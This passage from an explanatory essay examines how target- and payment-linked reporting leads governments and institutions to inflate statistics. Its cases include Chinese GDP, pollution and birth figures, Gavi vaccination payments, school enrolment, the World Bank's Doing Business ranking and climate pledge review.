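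However, the jump is in raw promotion rates, and the party may send officials it already intends to promote to cities that are already booming. Specialists also disagree about how much performance matters. *Meritocracy or Patronage* challenges the view that the party promotes on merit, arguing that it neglects the conflict between an official's competence and their loyalty. Even if patronage decides most promotions, an official without a patron still has a reason to care about the figures.

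Other targets could matter as much as growth. For decades birth control was among the top three priorities in cadre evaluation. *A reassessment of trends and rural–urban/regional differences in the total fertility rate* explains that under the "one-vote-down" rule, officials who failed in this one area could lose much of their pay or even their jobs. Growth has probably become less important since then. Li and colleagues treat Xi Jinping's 2014 move to play down GDP in evaluations as a turning point.

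### Growth rates just above the target

If officials can influence the growth figure and care about reaching the target, reported growth should cluster just above the target. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, compared the growth local governments reported with the targets they had announced. Prefectures narrowly met their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them, and provinces about four times as often.

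A preliminary draft, *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014), gives the counts for 2002 to 2012.

| | Prefectures | Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | 2,442 | 341 |
| Average growth target | 13.1% | 10.2% |
| Average reported growth | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Share that met the target | 72% | 92% |
| Reports that just met it | 118 | 17 |
| Reports that just missed it | 12 | 4 |

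("Just" means within 0.1 percentage points for prefectures and 0.2 for provinces.)

The draft's ratio for prefectures was almost ten, twice the published one, so the exact ratio evidently depends on choices about data or method. Even a ratio of five is far more than chance would produce. The provincial ratio is less reliable, because in the draft it is based on only 21 reports.

Rounding could explain part of the pattern. Targets are usually round numbers, and a statistician who rounds growth of 11.9% to 12% puts the report exactly on a target of 12%. The draft found similar crowding at one full point above the target. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a wish for a better-looking success, but rounding would produce it too. Kefan Chen tested for this with two decades of data on city targets. There were about 1.5 to 2 times as many reports at the target as a smooth curve would predict, and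 allowing for round numbers barely changed the result. (This ratio is lower than five partly because it compares the crowded point with the number expected there, rather than with the unusually empty point just below.)

The bunching is also strongest where one would expect officials to need a good figure. Lyu and colleagues found more of it under governors who had been in office longer and under those without connections to higher-level officials. In the draft, the bunching was stronger from 2008 to 2012, when growth was slowing, than in the preceding boom years.

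### Electricity, taxes and the sum of the provinces

Lv and colleagues cite a leaked American diplomatic memo from 2007 in which Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, called the GDP figures unreliable. Li, then party secretary of the northeastern province of Liaoning, told the ambassador that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead.

Electricity consumption is a useful check on reported GDP because factories and offices need electricity and officials have little reason to falsify the consumption figures. From 2000 to 2009, reported provincial GDP growth was about one percentage point higher relative to growth in electricity consumption in years when a province changed its party secretary or governor. A good GDP figure is most useful in those years, either to an outgoing leader hoping for promotion or to a new one hoping to impress. The difference remained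 after allowing for industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector, which uses less electricity than industry.

This is good evidence that politics affects the figures, but it does not show how much officials exaggerate in total. Comparing one year with the next would not detect an official who adds two points every year. The departing leader may also have spent heavily on something that uses little electricity, though the effect remained after controlling for construction.

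The National Bureau of Statistics calculates national GDP separately, combining local data with economic censuses and records of land sales, vehicle registrations and foreign trade. If everyone measured correctly, the provincial GDP figures would add up to the national one. Chen and colleagues found that after 2003 the provincial total was higher than the national figure. The excess was about 6% of GDP in 2006 and stayed at about 5% afterwards.

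All of this excess came from industry when measured by production, and from investment when measured by spending. In some years the bureau's own figures confirm that it cut the local numbers. In 2007, for instance, the large industrial firms in its annual survey reported more value added than its national accounts showed for all industrial firms.

The excess of the provincial sum over the national total does not directly measure lying. Two provinces may count the same output, and in the mid-1990s the provincial figures added up to 4 to 6% less than the national total, which exaggeration by provincial officials cannot explain.

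A steady excess of 5% would not distort growth rates much, as in Nove's law of equal cheating. But Chen and colleagues argue that local exaggeration increased after 2008 while the bureau went on subtracting about the same share, so some false growth began to enter the national figures. They tested this with value-added tax, reasoning that tax receipts should grow at about the same rate as the output being taxed. A firm may report invented sales to statisticians to please local officials, but it will not want to pay tax on them. Using tax data for industry, construction and trade, they estimated that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate. They also estimated that investment in 2016 was lower than the official figure by about 7% of GDP.

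Tax receipts can also change because a government alters its rates or collects more strictly. Chen and colleagues therefore used a second method. They estimated how local GDP had moved with night-time lights, electricity, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue before 2008, and used that relationship to predict GDP afterwards. The predictions also implied that the bureau had subtracted too little. The second method has its own weakness, because an economy moving from factories to services needs less electricity and freight for the same GDP. But the two methods gave similar corrections for the same provinces, which would be unlikely if both were wrong.

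Li and colleagues consider accusations that China deliberately falsifies its national figures "likely misplaced" and cite research suggesting that official growth may even be too low. The case that local figures are inflated is stronger than the case for any particular correction to the national figures, because the national statistics bureau itself reduces the local figures.

### Real output and real debt

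Officials can also meet a growth target by increasing production, for instance by ordering a steelworks to run extra shifts late in the year. Bunching of reported growth rates at or just above the target is therefore not enough to show that officials falsified the figures.

In their draft, Lv and colleagues tried to separate real growth from falsified growth. They predicted each province's growth from changes in electricity use, freight and bank loans, and treated the remainder as falsified. The remainder showed a break at zero, while the predicted growth showed no clear break at the target. This is weak evidence of falsification, though they considered it strong. On average, the three indicators explained only 9.4% of the differences in growth between provinces, so the remainder must include a great deal of real growth. The break at zero is also hard to interpret, since a remainder of zero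 means only that growth matched the prediction, whether or not the province met its target.

Another result in the draft points to real effort. The bunching was clear in provinces with large increases in government spending or bank lending, and statistically insignificant in the others.

Kefan Chen had much better data for this question, about 300,000 annual records from manufacturing firms that combine each firm's accounts with its energy use and pollution. Output, energy use and pollution all jumped at the point where a firm's city just met its growth target. Output that exists only on paper uses no energy and causes no pollution, and Chen estimates that over 80% of the jump in output was real. Inventories also rose, which suggests that some of these goods had no buyers. The target distorted real production, because factories made more goods to help the city reach it rather than to meet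 demand.

A good year for local factories also helps a city reach its target, so some of the jump may not be a response to pressure. But the jump was larger in cities that had fallen behind earlier in the year, as one would expect if officials were pushing firms to catch up.

The 80% applies to large manufacturers, not to GDP as a whole. Local statisticians have to estimate the output of small firms and the self-employed, and could add false output there without affecting Chen's data. Chen and colleagues found it odd that the official figures for 2013 to 2016 imply that these small producers' share of industrial output was growing, because it had been shrinking as the economy grew. Outsiders cannot check this, because the survey of small producers is not public.

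Debt is the other main evidence that officials change what happens in the economy. Chang and colleagues found that regions that fell short of their targets built more railways, highways, airports and subways, and paid for them by selling state land and borrowing. Building an airport adds to GDP even if few passengers ever use it. According to the working-paper version of the study, overly optimistic targets raised local government debt by the equivalent of 14% of GDP between 2011 and 2019.

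Officials don't need to borrow money to falsify growth figures, so this debt is strong evidence that they actually spent money to reach their targets, though not that they reported the spending accurately. By 2016 the provinces' combined investment figures exceeded the national figure by about 13% of GDP. Chang and colleagues also found that GDP growth had become a poorer guide to retail sales, company revenue and productivity. Either useless construction or false growth figures would have this effect.

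Both explanations are probably right, often for the same city. The firm data show that officials raised output, and the bureau's own corrections show that they also exaggerated it, but nobody has measured both in the same places and years.

### Ceilings on accidental deaths

Falsification is easier to identify when officials cannot fine-tune the true figure, as with accidental deaths. In 2004 the central government began giving each province ceilings for several kinds of such deaths, and exceeding one could hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that the number of reported totals dropped sharply just above the ceilings.

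Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they have little control over the exact number of deaths in a province. A sharp break at the death ceiling is therefore more suspicious than a similar break in growth rates, although a province could still close its mines in December after a bad year to stay under the ceiling. Reported deaths fell more where city officials also had safety incentives, which could mean either that workplaces were safer or that more people had a reason to hide deaths. Fisman and Wang also looked for a ratchet effect. A year with many deaths led to a higher ceiling the next year, but they found no sign that officials had reported extra deaths to raise it.

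### Blue-sky days

Air pollution is even harder to control exactly, because it depends on the wind. From 2000 the authorities published a daily pollution index for major cities and called a day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". The number of such days became part of officials' evaluations.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe the scoring for 2006 to 2010. Air quality was worth 20 points of a city's environmental grade. A city with automatic monitoring received no points if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days and all 20 if more than 85% were. In between, with *p* as the share of blue-sky days, it received

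20 × (*p* − 30%)/55%.

One more blue-sky day a year was therefore worth about 0.1 points. This combines two forms of target discussed earlier, a threshold and a reward per unit. A day with an index of 101 earned nothing, and the city earned points for each day that met the threshold, up to about 310 days a year. A separate award for "model cities" had an annual threshold, which *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* gives as 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007.

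Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They reasoned that a city can reduce its pollution by closing factories or banning cars, which may produce many days somewhat below the limit, but it cannot control the air precisely enough to create a sudden break in the readings at the limit. About half the cities had such a break in their readings for PM10, the coarse dust and soot that was usually responsible for a bad day. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue, had no such break.

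The researchers then compared pairs of cities with similar geography in the same province, using visibility as a rough guide to the true air quality. Suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility. Pollution builds up when there is little wind, so a city was less likely to get a good reading honestly, and good visibility made a false one more believable. This method does not show which city in a pair falsified its readings, and visibility is an imperfect guide to pollution. But the break and the weather pattern are hard to explain without false readings.

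Manipulation probably accounted for a modest share of Beijing's reported blue-sky days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, estimated the share at 4% to 16.8%, depending on the year.

Beijing may have gained more by moving its monitoring stations. Dialogue Earth reports that the city shut down its two most polluted stations in 2006 and began monitoring beyond its outermost ring road in 2008. Without these changes, it would have reported about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010. By comparison, 16.8% of a year's reported blue-sky days could be at most 61 days. The new stations' readings could all have been correct, so this is closer to reclassification than to falsification, and checking the instruments would not have revealed it.

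The central regulator also made the targets easier to meet. When growing traffic made the limit on nitrogen oxides hard to meet, it dropped them from the standards in 2000, and it did not include PM2.5, a finer and very harmful kind of particle, until 2012. Goodhart's remark about authorities that want to show success applies here.

### Birth quotas

Birth targets gave parents and officials a shared reason to hide children. Parents who had a child outside the quota faced fines, and officials who recorded too many births risked their careers. A Soviet steelworks that overstated its output had to persuade its customer to accept the shortfall, but the families most affected by a false birth count usually wanted it too.

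*China’s fertility change* cites reports that the 2000 census missed 19% of children under five. The 2010 census found 13 million people without household registration, most of them born outside the quota. Local family planning staff also had to keep the ratio of boys to girls at birth within limits, and *Change in China’s SRB* reports that they often manipulated the data to do so.

*Underreporting of births and infant deaths in rural China* (Merli 1998) looked for missing births by comparing the records of family planning officials in one northern county with those of the local health system, which faced less political pressure. Unlike the error from overstated meat production, the error from hiding a child may shrink with time, because the child may be counted in a later census.

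Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The limits of meritocracy*, used later census data to test whether false reports led the party to promote the wrong people. Mayors had targets for the rate of natural increase, which is births minus deaths per 1,000 people. A mayor who reported a rate one per 1,000 lower was 13% more likely to be promoted, about the same advantage as from a 10% increase in GDP. But mayors' actual performance, reconstructed from the census, did not predict promotion.

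The party apparently meant to reward good performance but rewarded good reports instead. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this result when people differ in their ability to manipulate a figure. Reported performance clearly predicted promotion and the census measure did not, although the census missed many children, and errors in it would weaken any link with promotion. Mayors also misreported less in years when government surveys made detection more likely, so at least some of the false reporting was deliberate.

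China's censuses put the fertility rate at 1.22 children per woman in 2000 and 1.18 in 2010, while other estimates for those years ranged from 1.4 to 1.8. The lowest of these estimates is close to the official figures, but the highest would mean that the official figures missed about a third of births.

### Admissions since 2017

Li Keqiang distrusted Liaoning's GDP figures in 2007. In 2017 the province's governor admitted that officials had fabricated fiscal revenue and GDP figures between 2011 and 2014. Kefan Chen puts the exaggeration at over 20%. State media quoted local officials who described an unspoken rule that they could meet any target set by their superiors, however difficult.

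Binhai New Area, a development zone in Tianjin, cut its reported GDP for 2016 from over 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. Officials attributed the change to both new statistical methods and the removal of inflated data, so it is unclear how much of it was due to falsification. The same is true of Shandong, which lowered its reported 2018 GDP by 12.8% after an economic census. In 2018 the statistics bureau publicised five cases of serious violations, including Binhai and Kailu county in Inner Mongolia. Across the five cases, officials had fabricated reports, told firms to submit false data and obstructed inspectors.

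Admitting that past figures were false can do a leader little harm, because earlier officials take most of the blame, as with the Greek government in 2009. A lower starting figure also makes later growth look faster. The admissions can still be true, but their timing may reflect a change of leaders more than a change in the amount of lying.

Beijing has since introduced unified accounting, under which the national bureau leads the calculation of provincial GDP instead of leaving each province to produce its own total. This removes the easiest way to falsify the figure, which was to adjust the final number, and it should stop two provinces from counting the same output. But the calculation still needs data from firms, and local officials have power over firms' land, permits and loans.

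The bureau had already tried to bypass local statisticians in 2012, when it began having firms enter their figures directly into a central database. Chen and colleagues note that local governments still found ways to influence the data. In a round of inspections in 2021, the authorities held 278 people accountable for violations and found that some local governments had forced firms to inflate their reports by 20%. More recently, the founder of the vehicle maker Reading Motors publicly accused a county party secretary of pressing the company to falsify 4.7 billion yuan of output and sales from March 2022. If the accusation is true, a single company supplied a large false figure for its county, and a central office adding up the reports would have had no reason to notice.

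### The 2026 campaign

In 2026 the party ran a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of political performance". In June, as part of the campaign, the party's anti-corruption commission and a central working group published three cases, which Wei (2026) describes in *Just how far are China’s local officials going*.

The city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. It had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then valued the plots at up to 500 million yuan each, and the companies paid the city fees for them. The city recorded the fees as revenue and returned the money to the companies as compensation for land. One plot went through this process 18 times. The scheme resembles the case of the Ukrainian potatoes in 1960, because every payment was documented but the city gained no revenue.

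In Jiuquan, in the northwestern province of Gansu, district officials described a real landscaping project as flood control and water pollution work to obtain 56 million yuan from special treasury bonds. They wanted money rather than a better score. The third case, from Zhejiang province, concerned hidden debt.

None of the three cases involved GDP growth. Officials may have started falsifying other figures as growth became less important to their careers and harder to falsify. But the party chose these cases to teach a lesson, and three examples are too few to show what most officials do.

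The statistics bureau then published a five-year plan on 16 September, which Wang (2026), in *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布*, summarises for the state news agency Xinhua. The bureau promises to consolidate unified accounting of regional GDP and investigate more major cases of fraud. It also promises to act against officials and firms that overstate figures, conceal them or refuse to report them, and to publicise typical cases.

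New rules on firms followed on 16 October and took effect on 1 December. According to *我国进一步完善统计严重失信企业信息公示制度* (Wang, 2026), the bureau will now keep the names of firms guilty of serious statistical dishonesty public for one to three years, instead of one year. Firms must wait a year instead of six months before applying to have their reputation restored, and their names stay public during an appeal.

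Harsher penalties for firms could make it harder for officials to find accomplices. A manager who risks three years on a public list has more reason to refuse when a mayor asks for false sales figures. But a firm that refuses may lose a loan or a permit, and the mayor's reward for a good figure is unchanged. If managers fear the mayor more than the list, the rules will mainly punish firms for false figures that officials demanded.

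## Payments, rankings and pledges in reports to international bodies

International organisations cannot dismiss a government for filing a false report, as the Chinese Communist Party can dismiss a mayor, and most need the government's permission even to look at its records. Instead they pay for results, lend cheaply to poor countries, publish rankings, or ask governments to set their own goals. A government's reasons for misreporting depend on which of these methods is used. One that wants cheap loans, for example, may prefer to look poorer than it is.

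### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began work in 2000. Under an early scheme called immunisation services support, it gave a country start-up grants for two years. After that, it paid $20 for each child above the baseline year's total who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, or whooping cough (DTP3). The government supplied the numbers by adding up its clinics' reports.

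One would expect Gavi's payments, like any payment per unit, to lead to exaggeration without bunching. Because Gavi paid only for the increase, a small error in the total could also change the payment a great deal. Suppose a country vaccinated 1,000,000 children in the baseline year and 1,100,000 in a later one. An accurate report would earn it $2 million. If it overstated the later total by 10%, deliberately or by mistake, it would report 1,210,000 children and earn $4.2 million.

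Gavi checked the reports before paying rewards. *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, describes how auditors visited 24 clinics in each country, counted the vaccinations in the clinics' registers, and divided that count by the number the clinics had reported to their districts. A country passed if the ratio was at least 80%. Of the 41 countries audited between 2002 and 2005, 21 failed.

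The test was lenient and hard to interpret. A country could pass after reporting a quarter more vaccinations than its registers showed. Because the auditors started from the register, they could not tell if a nurse had entered a child who never came. A clinic that had lost its register would look dishonest even if its reports were correct.

### Official counts and household surveys

Interviewers can check vaccination outside the clinic by visiting families, looking at children's vaccination cards and questioning their mothers. Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation*, used such surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) gives some of the official figures for comparison.

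| | Official figure | Survey-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage in 1999 | 81% | 69% |
| Global coverage in 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children vaccinated in 51 countries in the scheme | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Gavi's payments to those countries | $290 million paid | $150 million due |

Six of the 51 countries overstated their increase by a factor of four, and another ten by a factor of more than two. Twenty-three overstated it by a smaller factor, and eight understated it. Officials in Niger and Mali reported coverage of almost 100%, while surveys put it closer to 50%.

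Most of the gap in global coverage predated Gavi. It was already 12 percentage points in 1999 and grew to 16 by 2006. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap in each country widened when the payments began, and found that it did, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. But Lim told the University of Washington that the researchers did not know exactly why, and mentioned poor record-keeping and supervisors' targets as possible causes.

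The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) pointed out that mothers' answers were only about 70% consistent from one survey to another, and that surveys may miss vaccinated children. This is a serious objection to the figures for Niger and Mali. It is less damaging to the finding about payments, because a survey that misses the same share of children every year still shows roughly the right trend. A more troubling complaint was that Lim and colleagues had filled in many missing years using statistical methods they described only in words. The critic also found it odd that eight governments had understated their progress, since an official who wanted more money would never do that. Honest error can explain those eight cases, but it could also explain some of the overstatements.

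Gavi disputed the amount in its *Immunisation services support ISS update*, which put the possible overpayment at $30 million to $40 million across eight countries, including about $33 million authorised for a single country. Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had counted start-up grants as rewards and included two countries that never received a reward. The first objection is plausible, since rewards of $20 each for 13.9 million children would total only $278 million.

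But Gavi's own benchmark was less independent. Gavi compared the official counts with estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the children's agency UNICEF. The two organisations start from the country's own figures and then adjust them, as Gavi's later deputy chief executive Anuradha Gupta explained. Gavi also had an interest in a low number, because it had deliberately left the data to governments to strengthen their own systems.

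Another test is whether coverage was exaggerated more for the vaccine that earned money than for those that did not. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, matched 71 national surveys with official figures for children due for vaccination between 2009 and 2013. Official DTP3 coverage was higher than survey coverage by a median of 27 percentage points. The gap for the other vaccines and doses was 26 to 30 points, so DTP3 coverage was exaggerated no more than theirs.

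This counts against the idea that staff routinely inflated only the figure that earned payment. It is weaker evidence against their inventing children, because a clinic that makes up a visit can make up every vaccine due that day. The data also come from years when Gavi was phasing out the scheme. Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations recorded on a card, so every lost card widened the gap. Still, the gap for the tuberculosis vaccine, which babies should receive soon after birth, was nearly the same as for the third dose of DTP. That suggests a general weakness in the records.

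One such weakness is the population estimate. Officials calculate coverage by dividing the doses given by the estimated number of children, so an estimate that is too low makes coverage look too high. Of 323 African measles campaigns from 2001 to 2025, 107 had reported coverage above 100%, according to *Insights from 25 Years of Measles and Measles–Rubella Vaccination Campaigns*. Gavi paid per child, however, so a wrong population estimate alone would not have earned a government money.

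Sandefur and Glassman (2015) also concluded, in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, that governments had misreported to Gavi. According to *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the Center for Global Development's summary of their work, the payments led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries. An effect of that size fits the other evidence. The payments probably made an existing exaggeration somewhat worse, and because Gavi paid only for increases, even a small exaggeration was expensive.

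The programme also vaccinated more children. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to estimate that vaccination against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose by about eight percentage points in eligible countries, with an uncertainty range of two to 14 points.

### Governments misled by clinics and schools

A government may believe the false figures it sends abroad. Sandefur and Glassman found this in primary education, where schools had misled ministries. Across 46 surveys in 21 African countries, official enrolment grew about a third faster than survey-based enrolment. The gap between the two measures was 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished school fees, and it grew by roughly ten points afterwards.

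When school fees were abolished, the government replaced parents as the payer for each pupil. Parents know whether their child goes to school, just as the managers of a Soviet factory knew whether their steel had arrived. A ministry that pays a grant per pupil relies on the school's own count. In Kenya and Rwanda, the two series began to diverge at about the time the central government started paying such grants. Some of the extra pupils may have been real children who enrolled when school became free and soon stopped coming. The grant gives head teachers a financial reason not to check whether these children still attend, and leaving them on the register inflates the count without inventing any pupils.

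Payments to individual health workers can have the same effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some Nigerian vaccinators earned more if they recorded more vaccinations, but many people did not want the vaccine. *Examining corruption risks in the procurement and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines* quotes one vaccinator as saying, "We will definitely forge the data". Some vaccinators entered invented names and telephone numbers. Others found people who wanted a vaccination card without the injection. Like the Chinese parents of unregistered children, these people had no reason to complain.

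In Ethiopia the exaggeration continued without Gavi's payments per child. *Estimation of Ethiopia’s immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) reports that the clinics' figures implied DTP3 coverage above 95% from 2015, but surveys found 53% in 2016 and 61% in 2019. A health ministry official interviewed for *In-depth reasons for the high proportion of zero-dose children in underserved populations* said that many districts had reported more vaccinations than their vaccine supplies allowed, and that nobody had been held accountable. Superiors sometimes refused to accept low figures, which pressured health workers to revise them.

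Gupta wrote that leaders in several countries Gavi supports, such as the president of Chad, were still receiving data that concealed shortfalls. In such a country, somebody knows the national report is false, but the minister who signs it may not. Threatening the minister would then do little good unless it led the ministry to check its clinics.

### Aid for countries that look poor

Donors and development banks use national income per person to decide which countries can receive aid on the easiest terms, including concessional loans, which have low interest rates and long repayment periods. A government just above an income limit could gain by reporting a slightly lower figure.

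Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, call this "aid-seeking data management" and argue that it should appeal most to governments that depend on aid. If the practice were common, reported incomes should bunch just below the limit, but too few countries are near the limit at any time for a strong test.

A government that uses outdated methods to calculate GDP could appear far poorer than it is by postponing an update, without falsifying any figures. When Nigeria updated the basis of its calculation in 2014, its GDP figure rose by 89%. Nigeria published the higher figure, so it was not hiding income, but the size of the rise shows how much an outdated method can understate GDP. If a government did postpone an update in order to look poor, an inspector would find it hard to prove that motive.

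The same government usually also has reasons to look rich, since voters and investors like growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) measured the effect of that motive by comparing reported GDP with night-time light seen from satellites. This light increases with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake.

Suppose that a 10% increase in light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. Either autocracies produce more for the same increase in light, or they exaggerate their GDP. Martinez found a difference of this kind that remained after allowing for many characteristics of the countries. It was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 4% as 5.4%. The Becker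 Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives an extreme example of what can happen without democratic checks. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an earlier version of the study, adds that the exaggeration was larger after countries became ineligible for foreign aid. An eligible government could lose access to cheap loans if it exaggerates its growth, but it no longer has that reason for restraint once it becomes ineligible.

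This is evidence that the limit affects the figures, but it does not show that any government understated its income. A government that exaggerates by 1% while eligible and by 3% afterwards would produce the same pattern. Exaggeration may also be partly the cause of crossing the limit, since a government that begins to exaggerate will reach it sooner.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

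The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Bank staff collected the data from private-sector contributors in each country, which should have removed governments' main opportunity to falsify it, but the staff themselves altered the results in at least two editions.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the data irregularities for the Bank. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

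| Economy and edition | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, legal rights and taxes | 78th place instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | A legal rights score and the time needed to comply with a new tax | Moved ahead of Jordan on the list of top improvers |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | The time needed to comply with a similar tax | No change in overall rank |
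| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Left out reforms in three areas | Dropped from the list of top improvers |

In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital. China was its third-largest shareholder, as the Press Herald noted, and Chinese officials complained repeatedly that 78th place did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, although its score had improved, because countries close to it in the ranking had improved more.

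Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with data from Hong Kong included, which would have raised it to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. Someone then suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have raised competing countries too. Finally, a few managers searched for data points about which there was some "reasonable question" and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly one point, which moved it up seven places. A senior director said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

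Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, in a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report, denied helping to revise it, but the investigators found an email in which he approved the changes.

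For the 2020 edition, Djankov, by then a director, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place among the top improvers. An employee went to Jordan and found that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, partly on subjects that Doing Business measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that this advice would improve the country's results. The investigators thought that the payments and his prediction could have motivated him.

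Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points because Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the people who supplied the data. His suspicion was not absurd, but an internal check had confirmed most of the reforms. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

Some of the altered values may have been defensible on their own. Experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, for instance, and a manager said this disagreement made it an ideal place to add a point. But the managers looked only for doubtful values they could change in China's favour. If they had examined every country's doubtful values with equal care, the changes might have cancelled out. Machen and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the data, but they concluded that staff had knowingly made inappropriate changes.

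Employees went along with this mainly because the orders came from the top of the Bank and they feared retaliation. Some had short-term contracts and might have had to leave the United States if the Bank did not renew them. The Greek statisticians were in a similar position, but at the Bank the pressure came from inside the institution that did the scoring. The Bank had no authority over the governments it ranked, but it needed them as shareholders and customers.

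In September 2021 the Bank closed the report, saying that trust in its research was "vital", according to The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*. The two investigated editions do not show how often staff had altered earlier ones. Despite the falsification, governments still had an interest in doing well honestly. Kim had encouraged Chinese officials to pass reforms that would raise China's rank under the existing method, and the Bank sold advice on how to do so. A government that followed that advice might have made life easier for companies in general, or only improved the rules that the report measured.

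### Governments that grade themselves

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks and other health emergencies, each government grades its own readiness every year in areas such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and sends the grades to the WHO. Since 2016, governments have also been able to invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts and national officials discuss similar areas and agree on scores.

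If a government grades itself higher than the experts do, that is weak evidence of falsification, because the descriptions of each level leave room for judgement and the two exercises may take place in different years. Close agreement doesn't prove honesty, because the external evaluation begins with a self-assessment by national officials. Governments also choose whether to invite the experts, and those with more to hide have less reason to invite them.

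### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. A government must submit a target and report its emissions and progress, but the treaty does not oblige it to reach the target. Independent experts review the report and identify "areas of improvement", and other governments then discuss the country's progress. The treaty requires this process to be "non-punitive", so a government that falls short faces no fine.

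This arrangement should give governments less reason to file false reports. A Soviet factory director who admitted missing the plan lost a bonus, while a government that admits missing its climate target risks mainly embarrassment. But the government also faces little penalty for emitting too much, which is a weakness of the arrangement.

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review by others changes what people promise and what they do. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five players.

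The group also faced a possible catastrophe that would cost each player €20. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip above 50 reduced the risk by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. The 25 black chips were not enough to reduce the risk, so a group also had to contribute expensive red ones to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

Each chip contributed beyond the first 50 was worth an average of €0.40 to every player in reduced risk, plus the €0.05 payment. A player who contributed a red chip lost €1 and got back €0.45, while the group as a whole gained €2.25. Everyone would have been better off if all players had contributed all their chips, but each player did best by keeping their own.

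The players first proposed a target for the whole group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced individual pledges and contributed in two rounds. Neither targets nor pledges were binding, and players could see each other's pledges and contributions. Ten groups played without a review. In the others, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect payments.

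| When players graded each other | Change in the proposed group target, in chips | Contributions compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | +12.9 | No clear difference |
| Between the two rounds of contributions | +5.9, possibly due to chance | No clear difference |
| After both rounds | +13.1 | 19% higher, but could be chance |

Individual pledges were also higher with a review, though the evidence was sometimes weak. Contributions changed much less. Even where they rose most, the average risk of catastrophe was 62%, compared with 84% without a review. In every version of the game, the average pledge was below the group's target and the average contribution was below the average pledge.

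Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions. Reviewed groups set higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Players who had pledged more, or who expected more from the others, also contributed more. Still, many players who made high pledges contributed little, though low pledges were rarely followed by high contributions.

The players also graded themselves, and gave themselves better grades than others gave them. When the review came last, the average grade from others was 3.6 and the average self-grade was 2.4. The players had no reason to lie, since nobody else saw the self-grades and nothing depended on them. Officials who grade their own health ministry generously may likewise believe the scores they give.

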